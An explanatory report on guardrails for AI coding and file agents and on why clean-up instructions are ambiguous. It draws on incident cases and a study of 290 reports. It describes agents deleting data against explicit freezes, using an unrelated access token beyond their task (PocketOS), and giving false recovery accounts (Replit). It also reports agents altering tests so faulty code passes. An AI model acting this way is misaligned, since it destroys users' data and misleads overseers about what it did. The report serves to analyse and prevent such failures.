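# Guardrails for AI agents that act on files and systems, and why agents misread instructions to delete

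## What is a guardrail for an agent that can change files?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly issuing commands and reading their results until it judges the task done. The best-known agents, such as Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, write software. Many run on people's computers, where they can create, change and delete files. A guardrail is anything that limits what such an agent does, either by influencing the model's choices or by blocking actions it has already chosen.

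Even ordinary tasks call for guardrails. When people ask an agent to clear a cache, tidy a folder or free disk space, it occasionally deletes something they wanted to keep. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, many of which describe lost data.

### A folder with six things in it

Take a user who is working in a project folder and tells an agent to "delete the temporary files". The folder holds these six items:

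| Item | What it is | Under version control? | The user wants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tmp/upload-001.tmp` | A leftover from an upload | No | Gone |
| `build/cache/` | Intermediate results that the build program can recreate | No | Gone |
| `tmp/session.db` | A small database that a running program is using | No | Kept |
| `settings.tmp.yaml` | Configuration that a program reads at every start | Yes | Kept |
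| `.env` | Settings and passwords | No | Kept |
| `report.bak` | The only copy of an old report | No | Kept |

The intended set is the files the user would agree to lose if they saw the full list. Here, those are the leftover upload and the cache. A destructive action removes or overwrites data and can't easily be reversed. Deleting `report.bak` is destructive, but deleting `build/cache/` hardly is, since the next build recreates it after some waiting.

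Two of the six, `settings.tmp.yaml` and `.env`, are configuration files. A program reads its configuration file for settings such as which database to connect to, which features to switch on, and what language to show. The file is usually plain text and often small, but a small file can still be important because a few dozen lines can hold the settings of a large system. On macOS and Linux, ordinary folder listings leave out files whose names begin with a dot, like `.env`, and programmers use this to keep settings out of the way. Each program looks for a particular file name, so a file that somebody once called "tmp" as a stopgap may still be the one it reads years later.

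A configuration file can even be empty. Scripting OS X's *Terminal Primer* (2017) explains that on macOS, a file called `.hushlogin` in the user's home folder suppresses the "Last Login" message in new terminal windows. The file needs no contents because only its existence matters. A clean-up that removed every empty file would therefore change how the machine behaves.

Losing `.hushlogin` does little harm. When other configuration files disappear, the program may fail to start, or it may start with its built-in defaults, which can be worse if those defaults point at the wrong database and nobody checks. The failure often comes late, because a running program may keep its settings in memory and work normally until the next restart, perhaps days after the clean-up. Some configuration exists in only one place. In one report that Zhong and colleagues describe, an agent installing an MCP server,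 a connector that links agents to outside tools, corrupted the settings file and then deleted it, and the user lost every server configuration and access token in it.

Deleting the running program's database, `tmp/session.db`, can cause a similarly delayed failure. On Unix-like systems, deleting a file removes its name immediately, but the operating system keeps the contents until the last program using the file closes it. The program may therefore keep running normally for a while, and the data is lost when it stops.

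Version control is software that records successive states of a project's files, so that people can see what changed and restore earlier versions. Most people use Git. A user tells Git which files to track and from time to time saves their current state, which programmers call a commit. If someone later deletes a tracked file, one command restores the last committed version, but not any changes made since. Git cannot restore untracked files. Most projects also have a file called `.gitignore`, which lists what Git should skip, such as caches, temporary folders, very large files, and anything containing passwords, which would otherwise be shared with everyone who has a copy of the project. Zhong and colleagues point out that the skipped files are therefore often the sensitive ones. They add that Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder, `.git`, which an agent can delete or overwrite like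 any other.

So in the example folder Git protects only `settings.tmp.yaml`. The other five items are not safe just because the project is "in Git". The command `git clean -xfd` deletes everything in the folder that Git does not track, including skipped files. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists it among the dangerous operations that a simple instruction like "clean the folder" can mask. In the example it would keep `settings.tmp.yaml` and delete the other five items, three of which the user wants to keep.

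### From a sentence to a missing file

Between the user's sentence and the file system stands the harness, the program around the model that runs its commands and applies checks to them. As Anthropic defines the terms, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle of model and harness as his employer, OpenAI, built it into Codex. With the example folder it might go like this:

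1. The user types "delete the temporary files". The harness puts this sentence at the end of a longer text, the prompt, which already contains descriptions of the available tools, notes on which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask, and the name of the current folder.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to the harness. In this case it produces a tool call that asks for a listing of the folder and its subfolders.
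3. The harness runs the listing and appends the output to the prompt. The model now has the names of the six items. It has none of their contents, and no sign that a program is using `session.db`.
4. Going by the names, the model requests a shell command, a line of text that tells the operating system to run a program. The line is `rm -r tmp build/cache`, which removes both folders with everything in them.
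5. The harness applies its checks and hands the line to the shell. The file system drops the entries. `rm` prints nothing when it succeeds, so the harness has an empty result to give back to the model.
6. The model writes "I've deleted the temporary files", and control returns to the user.

The command deleted the leftover and the cache, as the user wished, but it also deleted the database. The result in step 5 would have been just as empty if the command had removed only the right files, so the model's closing message is no evidence that the job went well. A real task can be much longer. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user, and it could pick the wrong target in any of them.

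The model only produces text. To delete a file, the harness must run the command and the operating system must allow it. Either one can therefore stop a deletion without relying on the model's judgement.

How much the harness can check depends on the tool. Zhong and colleagues distinguish built-in tools from the shell tool. Built-in tools cover common jobs such as reading, writing and searching files. The harness carries out these jobs itself, so it can look at the path in each request and refuse. The shell tool passes a line of text to another program, whose workings the harness does not control. Of the six harnesses they compared, only Cursor's has a built-in tool with "delete" in its name. In the others, a deletion will often go through the shell, where checking is harder.

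The operating system normally doesn't stop an agent from deleting its user's files. A command's permissions depend on the account that runs it, and an agent's commands usually run under the user's own account. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude can do anything that its user could do from the command line. File permissions that stop a stranger from deleting `report.bak` therefore don't stop an agent running under the user's account.

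The trash doesn't help either, because `rm` bypasses it. When someone deletes a file in the Finder, the Mac's file manager, the Finder moves it to a hidden folder, where it stays until the user empties the trash. Windows also has both kinds of deletion, and Microsoft's *del*, the reference page for the Windows delete command, warns that users can't retrieve a file deleted with the command. The manual page for `rm` from GNU coreutils, the standard set of basic Linux commands, says that someone with enough expertise or time might be able to recover some of the contents. The data generally stays on the disk until something else overwrites it. Most users have little chance of recovering it, and people who are used to the trash may well expect to get a file back after a shell command has deleted it.

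### Written rules and enforced guardrails

Suppose the user in the example wants to protect `.env` beforehand. They could use a written rule, a guardrail that exists only as text given to the model, by putting "never delete .env" in the project's instruction file, which Claude Code calls `CLAUDE.md` and loads at the start of every session. They could also configure the harness or the operating system so that the deletion fails. This is an enforced guardrail, which software outside the model applies regardless of what the model outputs.

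Anthropic describes its instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration" and says that strict compliance isn't guaranteed, especially when an instruction is vague or conflicts with another. It says that Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules, so instructions in a prompt affect what Claude tries to do but not what Claude Code allows. A written instruction can also be lost when a long session fills the space available for the prompt, because the harness then replaces the record with a summary (context compaction) that may omit instructions the user gave early in the conversation.

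Enforced guardrails aren't always better than written rules. They protect only what they cover, which can be less than it seems. A Claude Code rule against `rm` matches the text of the command, and Anthropic warns that the same program in a different form can get past it. Enforced guardrails are also coarse. A rule that blocks every `rm` saves `report.bak`, but it also keeps the leftover upload that the user wanted deleted. "Keep anything a running program is using" takes one line as a written rule, and a model that follows it could check whether `session.db` is in use before deleting it. It is almost impossible to express that rule as a pattern over command text.

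Guardrails can sit in seven places:

- Model training: the developer rewards the model, before release, for leaving people's work alone.
- Written rules: the user or the vendor puts instructions into the text that the model reads.
- Permissions: the harness allows a tool call, refuses it or puts it to the user, depending on the tool and the files involved.
- Command filters: the harness compares the text of each shell command with a list of patterns.
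- Sandbox: the operating system confines a command to certain files and networks.
- Approval: the harness holds an action until someone agrees to it.
- Undo: software keeps earlier copies, or holds changes apart from the real files, so that a person can reject them.

Training and written rules depend on the model's choices, so both can fail when the model chooses badly. OpenAI reports that it trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. Permissions, filters and sandboxes are enforced guardrails. Teaching slides from UT Austin classify enforced guardrails by what an agent can touch and when it must ask. Restricting one does not restrict the other. An agent confined to the project folder can still delete all six items in the example without asking, since all six are inside it.

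Approval is a mixed case because the harness enforces the pause but a person makes the decision, so its effectiveness depends on that person's attention. Increasingly, no person is involved. In recent versions of Claude Code, terminal sessions start by default in a mode where, according to Anthropic, an automatic risk classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. Undo also fits the definition imperfectly, because keeping copies does not limit what the agent does. It can make a destructive action reversible, provided that the copies include the affected file and someone notices the loss.

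An agent can also destroy files because of prompt injection or deliberate sabotage, but these raise separate problems and are outside the scope of this report. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. Sabotage can come from a person who directs the agent to do damage or from a model that pursues some aim of its own. Many of the same guardrails help against attacks, sabotage and mistakes, but the standard they have to meet is different. An attacker will look for the one form of a command that a filter misses, so a filter with a known gap gives little protection. An agent that has misjudged which files are temporary will usually write the deletion in its most common form, and the same filter may well catch it, as long as the model does not treat the refusal as an obstacle and try another command.

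## What has gone wrong, and what do the reports have in common?

Most accounts of agents destroying data come from the people who lost it, often in a social media post within a day or two. Four cases between July 2025 and April 2026 drew enough attention that journalists, companies or the users themselves added to the first account, so it is possible to trace each case from the request to the loss and see how much data was recovered.

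### Replit, July 2025

Replit runs a platform where people build software by telling an agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who work in business software, had spent nine days building an app there. He had declared what Fortune (2025) calls a "code and action freeze", meaning the agent should change nothing. By SaaStr's own account, he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

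The agent nevertheless deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent ran queries that returned no results, then issued the destructive commands. SaaStr says Replit had no means of enforcing a freeze, so the freeze was only a written rule. It adds that the app used a single database for testing and live data, which SaaStr's team hadn't realised, so ordinary development work gave the agent access to the live records.

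When Lemkin then asked about getting the data back, the agent replied that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, was impossible. This was wrong. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked, and The Stack quotes Replit documentation that describes a rollback covering "any database changes". Two accounts agree that the data was recovered but differ on who recovered it. Fortune credits Lemkin, while a Fast Company interview with Replit's chief executive, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit.

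Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve rollback and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr thinks the separation would have prevented the loss, but doubts that the planning mode is a real freeze.

### Google Antigravity, November 2025

Antigravity is Google's program for developing software with agents. The user in this case was a photographer and graphic designer from Greece, whom The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) identifies only as Tassos M. He isn't a professional developer, and he wanted a program that would let him rate photographs and sort them into folders by rating. While troubleshooting it, he needed to restart its server. According to Windows Central, that required clearing the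 cache, so he asked Antigravity to clear it.

The AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive While Clearing Project Cache* dates the incident to 27 November and reports that the agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`. On Windows, `rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` includes everything inside it, and `/q` skips the confirmation prompt. Because `d:\` is the top level of the D drive, the command deleted everything on it.

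Tassos had switched on Turbo mode, in which Antigravity runs commands without waiting for the user. He accepted part of the blame for that, but argued that Google was also to blame for building a tool with no guardrail against an obviously dangerous command. His attempts to recover the files largely failed, but he had copies of most of them on another drive. Google told The Register that it was aware of the report and was investigating.

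*CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's own developer forum, similarly reports that Antigravity wiped a C drive during a clean-up. Nobody appears to have confirmed it.

### Claude Cowork, February 2026

Cowork is an Anthropic agent for everyday computer work, such as organising files and drafting documents. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked it to organise his wife's desktop. It requested permission to delete temporary Microsoft Office files, and he agreed. It then deleted a folder with 15 years of her photographs, including pictures of their children, friends' weddings and travel.

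Davidov wrote that Cowork "tried renaming and accidentally deleted" the photo folder, although NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, which quotes his post, presents the loss as Cowork mistaking the photographs for temporary files. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* quotes a screenshot of the agent's own message, which places the mistake in a reorganisation of the photos. According to that message, a script ran the deletion command `rm -rf` on what should have been a separate, empty folder but was the existing photo folder. If that is right, Davidov approved one deletion but lost the photographs in another, which he does not mention being asked about.

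According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, Davidov couldn't find a copy of the files at first. The trash was empty because they had been deleted through the terminal. iCloud, Apple's online storage, had already synchronised the deletion. His wife had never set up Time Machine, the Mac's backup program, and recovery software found nothing on the disk. Apple's support staff then pointed him to a feature that restores files for 30 days after they disappear from iCloud Drive, and he watched tens of thousands of files load. The whole account rests on Davidov's posts and screenshot, so the AI Incident Database lists it as an allegation, under the title *Claude Cowork Allegedly Deleted Folder Containing 15 Years of Family Photos*.

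### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and customer records. It kept its live database with Railway, a company that rents out servers and storage. On 24 April an agent in Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that database with a single request.

The founder, Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He says the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch, roughly a login that doesn't fit. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, or virtual disk. It searched for an access token, a string that works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, without realising that it also allowed deletions. The agent used the token to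 send Railway a `volumeDelete` request, and nine seconds later the database was gone, apparently along with its backups.

Secondary accounts disagree about the task. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes the agent as "misinterpreting a routine task". Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, writes that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure and not strictly in a test environment. That may be another description of the same facts, since the task belonged to the test environment but the token gave access to the live one. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Neither statement gives much support to the OECD wording. The agent seems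 to have understood its task and then chosen a disastrous way around an obstacle.

The accounts also disagree about whether the data was lost, mainly because it was later recovered. When Crane wrote his statement, more than 30 hours after the deletion by his count, PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup. Its customers had no record of the people arriving to collect cars, and Crane was rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. A day later he announced that the data was back, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data", but the OECD summary still refers to "significant data loss". According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, say the restoration took 30 minutes once Cooper was involved. It is less clear when that half hour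 began, because Crane also wrote in his first statement that he alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes and got a reply.

A set of backups that Crane hadn't known about made the recovery possible. He had complained, quoting Railway's documentation, that wiping a volume also wipes its backups. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps another set elsewhere for disasters, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable.

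Crane wrote that every Railway token gives access to everything. Abdelwahab replied that Railway does offer narrower tokens, but conceded that the process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Deletions in Railway's web dashboard already took 48 hours to become final, and Railway has since extended the delay to deletions requested by programs, the route the agent used.

### What the four cases share

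None of these users had asked the agent to delete what they lost. Lemkin had asked for no changes to be made, Tassos had asked for a cache to be emptied, and Davidov had agreed to lose some Office files. The uncertainty about what counts as "temporary" in the example folder is a real problem, but it explains little here, because no reasonable reading of "clear the cache" includes a whole drive.

In each case, the system that received the command accepted it as valid. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's interface treated the agent's request like one from any other program with a valid token. Replit's agent had direct access to the live database, and `rmdir` and `rm` ran as usual. PocketOS's project contained written rules and, according to Crane, Cursor's own instructions to the model contained more. These rules did not stop the agent, and nothing outside the model checked whether the deletion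 made sense.

The data survived where there was a copy the command couldn't reach: Replit's saved states, Tassos's second drive, Apple's 30-day store and Railway's disaster backups. The agents' caution played no part in creating these copies, and Tassos was the only user who had clearly made his own.

Reports of this kind have continued. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* covered a developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The story rests on a Reddit post that the developer has since deleted, so it deserves less weight than the four cases above. A report on the technology site KOCPC that Claude Opus 5 mistook a Windows user's personal folder for a temporary one and deleted it also deserves less weight.

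### A study of 290 reports

Four famous cases may share features only because those features made them famous. Zhong and colleagues looked more broadly, gathering public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. PocketOS happened too late to be included. About 70% of the reports (205) are issues that users filed on GitHub, the site where many software projects track bugs. The rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws.

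Only 158 of the 290 reports are incidents with confirmed harm. Another 49 are exploits, in which somebody demonstrated a way to attack the agent, and 83 describe a weakness that had not yet been shown to hurt anyone. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290. They reviewed its output and refined their definitions as they went.

The study excluded duplicates and any report in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. The second rule filters out cases where users simply regretted an order, though the line can be hard to draw. Someone who tells an agent to "delete everything in `tmp`" and then turns out to need `session.db` from that folder did, in a sense, request its deletion. The study is therefore probably less informative about agents that follow an instruction literally than about agents that go beyond it.

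The impact figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits. Each percentage excludes reports that lack the relevant information, so the rows below have different denominators.

| Question | Findings | Percentage of |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | 44% overwrote data, 39% deleted it, 17% leaked secrets | Reports where the operation is known |
| Where was the harm? | 42% outside the project: 15% system files, 14% user files, 13% secrets | Reports where the location is known |
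| How did the agent react? | 68% carried on unaware, 21% recognised the harm and apologised, 11% gave a false account | Reports where the reaction is known |
| When did the user notice? | 83% at once, 10% later, 8% not at all | Reports where this is known |
| Could the user recover? | 40% no (23% total loss, 17% partial), 29% with substantial effort, 31% easily | Reports where the outcome is known |

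Overwriting is slightly more common than deleting, and it is harder to spot. If an agent emptied `report.bak` in the example folder, a listing would still show all six items. Some agents in the study cut files to zero bytes or replaced working code with placeholders. A guardrail that checks only for deletion commands would miss both.

In 42% of cases, the damage went beyond the project the agent was working on. Agents have legitimate reasons to leave the project folder, because programs read personal configuration files and installers write to shared locations. In one report, an agent trying to fix a single missing file that a program needed for its build removed the entire set of build tools.

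In most of the reports where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as though nothing had happened. Agents apologized in a minority of cases, including Antigravity and Cowork. Some agents gave false accounts of recovery that included made-up steps, as at Replit.

### Where the study puts the causes

Zhong and colleagues also checked whether the model, the harness or the user contributed to the problem in each of the 290 reports. The model contributed in 168, the harness in 218 and the user in 105. These add up to 491, so many reports have more than one cause. In the Antigravity case, for example, the model produced the wrong path, the harness passed it on, and the user had turned off the pause between those steps.

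The model's share divides as follows, again with overlaps:

- **Wrong goal (76 reports).** The agent does something other than what the user asked. Some agents deleted files when the user had asked them to archive or rename them. Others changed a test so that faulty code would pass it.
- **Wrong scope (50).** The agent understands the task but extends it too far. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. In the example folder, deleting `session.db` along with the leftover upload would belong here.
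- **Incorrect tool use (27).** The agent has the right aim but gets the command wrong. Misplaced quotation marks in one command wiped an entire drive.
- **Unfollowed instructions (56).** The user had given an explicit instruction and the agent didn't follow it. In 38 of these reports the model ignored it, and in 28 context compaction had removed it from the prompt. A better model may ignore fewer instructions, but it can't follow one that it no longer receives.

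The remaining category is prompt injection, with 21 reports.

A user would respond differently to each of these categories. More precise wording could help with wrong scope, but not with a misplaced quotation mark. The first three categories together account for 130 reports, more than twice as many as unfollowed instructions. So most of the model's failures in this collection don't involve an agent breaking an explicit rule, although the most widely told stories, such as Replit's, often do.

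The harness has the largest count, partly because of how the study defines its causes. It includes 147 reports of guardrails that failed and 130 of fixed policies that were too strict or too lax for the work. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Many of the 83 weaknesses are also likely to be harness flaws that hadn't yet harmed anyone. So the 218 means that something about the harness could have been better in three quarters of the reports, not that harnesses caused more losses than models did.

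In 80 reports, users had let the agent run without approval, and in 31, they got approval requests that didn't make clear what the command would do. The researchers attribute the first group partly to the harness's design, since some users would otherwise get hundreds of requests in a session.

### What public reports cannot show

These reports don't show how often such incidents happen. The study includes 158 confirmed incidents over about two years, for products with millions of users, but nobody knows how many times an agent cleaned up a folder without a problem, or how many losses went unreported. For the same reason, the 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex don't show that Claude Code is more dangerous. It may have more users, or users who are quicker to file a public issue.

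People also tend to report dramatic losses, such as a wiped drive, more than minor ones, such as a deleted source file that Git restores in a minute. Easy recoveries are therefore probably more common in practice than the study's 31%. The 83% who noticed at once are surely also overrepresented, because someone who never notices a missing file can't report it. The 8% who remained unaware are in the study only because security researchers described their cases, typically silent thefts of passwords and keys.

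Another problem with the recovery figures is that they depend on when each report was written. Anyone who classified PocketOS from Crane's first statement would have recorded a partial, irreversible loss, which would have been wrong by the following evening. Lemkin and Davidov both had reason to think their data was gone before they found a way to restore it. Users often write when they are most alarmed, and not all of them report later that they recovered their files.

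When a user asks an agent why it deleted something, the model generates an answer from the session so far, including the user's angry question. The answer may accurately describe which command the agent ran, since the session includes it. The stated motive is less reliable, because the model has no separate record of why it chose the command. Crane presents his agent's reply as a confession, "the agent on the record, in writing", but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises skepticism about such self-reported details.

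The agents' replies in these cases give good reason to doubt their explanations of their own actions. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, and quoted a rule against destructive Git commands. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a Git command, so the agent confessed to breaking a rule that, as worded, didn't cover what it had done. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", which doesn't identify a cause that anyone could check or fix.

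Antigravity's agent first wrote that its command had targeted the wrong folder. In a second message, quoted by Fudzilla, it blamed the system for mishandling the command and wrongly said that the files had bypassed the Recycle Bin because of the `/q` option. That option only suppresses the confirmation prompt, and `rmdir` bypasses the Recycle Bin with or without it. The command is known, but neither message establishes how a request to clear one project's cache became a command to remove everything on the D drive.

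## Why does "delete the temporary files" not say which files to delete?

A request to clear one project's cache has one sensible reading, and Antigravity's agent emptied a drive anyway. "Delete the temporary files" is a harder request, because several careful people could carry it out in the same folder and each remove something different. The sentence leaves four things open:

- What counts as temporary. The user may mean files with "tmp" in the name, files in a certain folder, files that nobody has used lately, or files that a program can make again.
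- Where to look. The project folder is the obvious place, but the computer also has temporary folders that all programs share, and the user's home folder is full of caches.
- What "delete" means. It can mean erasing a file, moving it to the trash, or archiving it somewhere out of the way. With a folder, it can mean removing the folder or only emptying it.
- Which exceptions go without saying. Hardly anyone adds "but not the database that the program is using".

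Even the choice between emptying a folder and removing it can matter. The `rm` command in the first section removes `tmp` itself, so a program that later tries to write there may fail.

### What "temporary" means on Linux

Linux's written conventions don't give "temporary" a single meaning. The *Filesystem Hierarchy Standard* (2026), which sets out which folders a Linux system should have and what belongs in each, provides two folders for temporary files. A program must not assume that files in */tmp* will still exist the next time the program runs, and the standard recommends emptying that folder whenever the computer starts. It forbids emptying */var/tmp* at startup, because programs use that folder for temporary files they need after a restart.

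Neither entry covers the `tmp` folder in the example. The slash at the front of `/tmp` marks a folder at the top of the file system, which all programs share. The project's `tmp` is an ordinary folder with the same name, and whoever set up the project decided what goes in it, including a live database.

Another convention goes by age. Most Linux distributions use systemd, a collection of programs that starts the computer and manages its background services. One of these programs, `systemd-tmpfiles`, removes old temporary files. By default, according to systemd's *Using /tmp/ and /var/tmp/ Safely*, it deletes files in `/tmp` after ten days and files in `/var/tmp` after 30 if no program has read or changed them in that time. Arch Linux's *tmpfiles.d* manual page explains that the tool checks several dates for each file, including when its contents were last read or changed and when details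 such as its permissions last changed, and keeps the file if any of these dates is recent.

The tool also makes exceptions, because some old files in temporary folders still matter. It skips any file or folder that a running program has locked to show other programs that it is in use. Administrators can also exempt particular paths. One example in the manual protects a folder inside `/var/tmp` that belongs to a tool called abrt, whose files must be kept however old they get. A lock could protect `session.db` from this kind of clean-up if it is the kind systemd checks for, but it wouldn't protect the file from `rm`, which doesn't check for locks.

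An agent can also misjudge a file's age from its dates. According to systemd's documentation, files just unpacked from an archive may carry old dates, which makes them immediate candidates for deletion. The default described in the manual should spare them, because unpacking a file also updates the date its metadata last changed. But an ordinary detailed listing shows only when the contents last changed, so an agent relying on it could mistake a file that arrived a minute ago for one that is years old.

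The *XDG Base Directory Specification* by Bastian, Karlitskaya and colleagues (2021) gives programs separate places in a user's home folder for configuration, data, state and cache, and defines cached data as non-essential. "State" includes logs, lists of recent files and undo history, which should survive a restart but don't matter enough to count as data. Someone clearing out temporary files might not mind losing the logs but be annoyed to lose the undo history. Another folder holds files that programs need only while the user is logged in, and the system may delete files there that no program has touched for six hours. So a file can count as old after six hours, ten days or 30 days, depending on where it is.

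This separation helps when programs follow it, but it doesn't cover project folders, where configuration, caches and people's own work are often stored together.

In 2004, the computer scientist Bryan Ford proposed on bford.info that programs put a file called `CACHEDIR.TAG` at the top of each cache folder, so that software could recognise a cache wherever it was. The tag means that a program can regenerate everything in that folder, including subfolders, from material stored elsewhere. The tag must begin with a fixed 43-byte text, so that software doesn't mistake an unrelated file with the same name for a tag and leave valuable data out of a backup.

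Ford intended the tag mainly to help backup programs skip caches. He accepted that an administrator might use it to clear them, but warned against system software automatically deleting old cache files, because some data takes a long time to regenerate. If the build program in the example writes a tag, that is good evidence that `build/cache/` can be deleted. A missing tag proves little, since many programs don't write one.

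### The tool that outgrew its name

The name `systemd-tmpfiles` has caused trouble. In June 2024, systemd 256 added an option called `--purge`, which deleted every file and folder that the tool's configuration had created. AlmaLinux, a Linux distribution, added a warning to its manual that these included `/home`, the folder that holds users' personal files. Linux Magazine's *Systemd Fixes Bug While Facing New Challenger in GNU Shepherd* reported that someone who ran the tool incorrectly to delete temporary files could lose everything in `/home`.

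In *tmpfiles footgun, apply directly to the forehead*, bluca (2024), who wrote as one of the developers, replied that "tmpfiles" was just an unfortunate old name and that the tool hadn't been about temporary files for years. Elsewhere in the discussion, bluca doubted that the reported loss had happened. The developers still changed the option in the next release so that it acts only on configuration files the user names.

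The current systemd manual warns that `--purge` usually isn't the command people want, and it recommends a dry run before any purge, which lists what the command would delete without deleting it. Of the tool's two other commands, `--clean` deletes files that have passed their age limit, and `--remove` deletes whatever the configuration marks for removal. A user who asks an agent to "clean up with tmpfiles" has not said which of the three to use, and the most natural guess from the wording may be wrong.

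### The example folder as sets

A name, a location, an age and the ability to be rebuilt are different kinds of evidence that a file is temporary. The example folder shows how far they can disagree. Let I be the intended set, which contains the leftover upload and the cache, and let D be the set that a particular rule deletes. The rule can go wrong in two ways:

- A wrongful deletion is an item in D but not in I, so the agent deletes something the user wanted to keep.
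- An omission is an item in I but not in D, so the agent leaves something the user wanted gone.

The age rule depends on dates, so suppose the user uploaded a file, ran the program and built the project this week, but hasn't opened the old report for a year.

| Rule: delete an item if... | What it deletes | Wrongful deletions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tmp" appears in its path | `upload-001.tmp`, `session.db`, `settings.tmp.yaml` | 2 | 1 (the cache) |
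| Git doesn't track it | Everything except `settings.tmp.yaml` | 3 | 0 |
| it is in the `tmp` folder | `upload-001.tmp`, `session.db` | 1 | 1 (the cache) |
| its name ends in `.tmp` | `upload-001.tmp` | 0 | 1 (the cache) |
| a program can rebuild it | `build/cache/` | 0 | 1 (the upload) |
| nobody has used it for 30 days | `report.bak` | 1 | 2 (both) |

None of these rules selects exactly the files the user wants deleted. The age rule does worst, because it deletes the only copy of the report and leaves all the rubbish. Combining two of the rules, "its name ends in `.tmp` or a program can rebuild it", happens to select the right files, but you can only know this combination is right if you already know what the user wants. In another folder, a `.tmp` file might contain somebody's unsaved work.

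The first two rules make three errors each, but one does far more damage than the other. If the agent deletes everything with "tmp" in its path, the database is the only serious loss, because the user can restore `settings.tmp.yaml` from Git and ask the agent again to delete the cache. If the agent deletes everything that Git doesn't track, the user loses the database, the passwords in `.env` and the only copy of the report.

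Wrongly deleting a file usually does more harm than failing to delete one, because it is harder to reverse. If the agent misses a file, the user loses some time and disk space but can ask again. To recover a wrongly deleted file, the user has to notice the mistake and have another copy. Leaving files in place can sometimes do more harm, since a full disk can stop programs from working and keeping a customer's personal data may break a legal duty to erase it. For ordinary tidying, though, an agent that is unsure about a file has good reason to leave it alone. The difference in harm also affects when the agent should ask.

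### Why people leave the exceptions out

In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how people can mean more than they say. He argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating with them, so they expect the speaker to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the purpose requires but no more. When the literal words don't seem to meet these expectations, listeners look for a meaning that does. Grice called what a speaker conveys this way, without saying it, an implicature.

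He thought the same expectations applied to practical work. Someone helping to repair a car who is asked for four screws should hand over four, not two or six. A colleague asked to "delete the temporary files" can reason in much the same way. The speaker wants a tidier folder and plans to keep working in it tomorrow, so the request can't include anything that would break the program. The speaker didn't mention the database because they both already knew it shouldn't be deleted.

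Reading an instruction literally means applying it to everything its words fit, and nothing else, without working out what the user meant. An agent that deletes `settings.tmp.yaml` because the name contains "tmp" has followed the words, but no colleague would think it had done what the user asked.

An agent that avoids literal readings still needs to share the user's context and background knowledge. Grice listed what a listener needs to work out an implicature: the usual meaning of the words, the expectation of cooperation, the context and some background knowledge. Both people must have all of this, and both must know or assume that they do. Somebody who has worked on the project for a year probably meets this condition, but an agent that has just listed six file names doesn't, and the user may talk to it as though it did.

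A user who says "delete the temporary files" without mentioning `report.bak` may think the file is obviously valuable, may think it is obviously rubbish, or may have forgotten that it exists. The instruction is the same in all three cases, so it is hard for the agent to tell which one applies.

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, argue that a complete instruction would have to list every relevant constraint and expectation, which is infeasible and would defeat the purpose of giving instructions in ordinary language. An agent therefore has to infer part of what the user wants from context and shared assumptions. Their tests with deliberately varied but harmless instructions show that current agents can get this badly wrong. Later tests examine, among other things, the wording of clean-up requests.

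### Would a more capable model know?

One objection is that modern language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they can interpret "temporary" as people use it and infer that nobody who asks for a tidy folder wants a broken program. If so, the ambiguity is a problem for simple scripts and should shrink as models improve.

A capable model can identify `.env` as a file that usually holds passwords, and a file ending in `.db` as probably a database. It can also search the project's code for the line that reads `settings.tmp.yaml` and check which files running programs have open. With these inferences and a few minutes of checking, it could avoid most of the wrongful deletions in the table.

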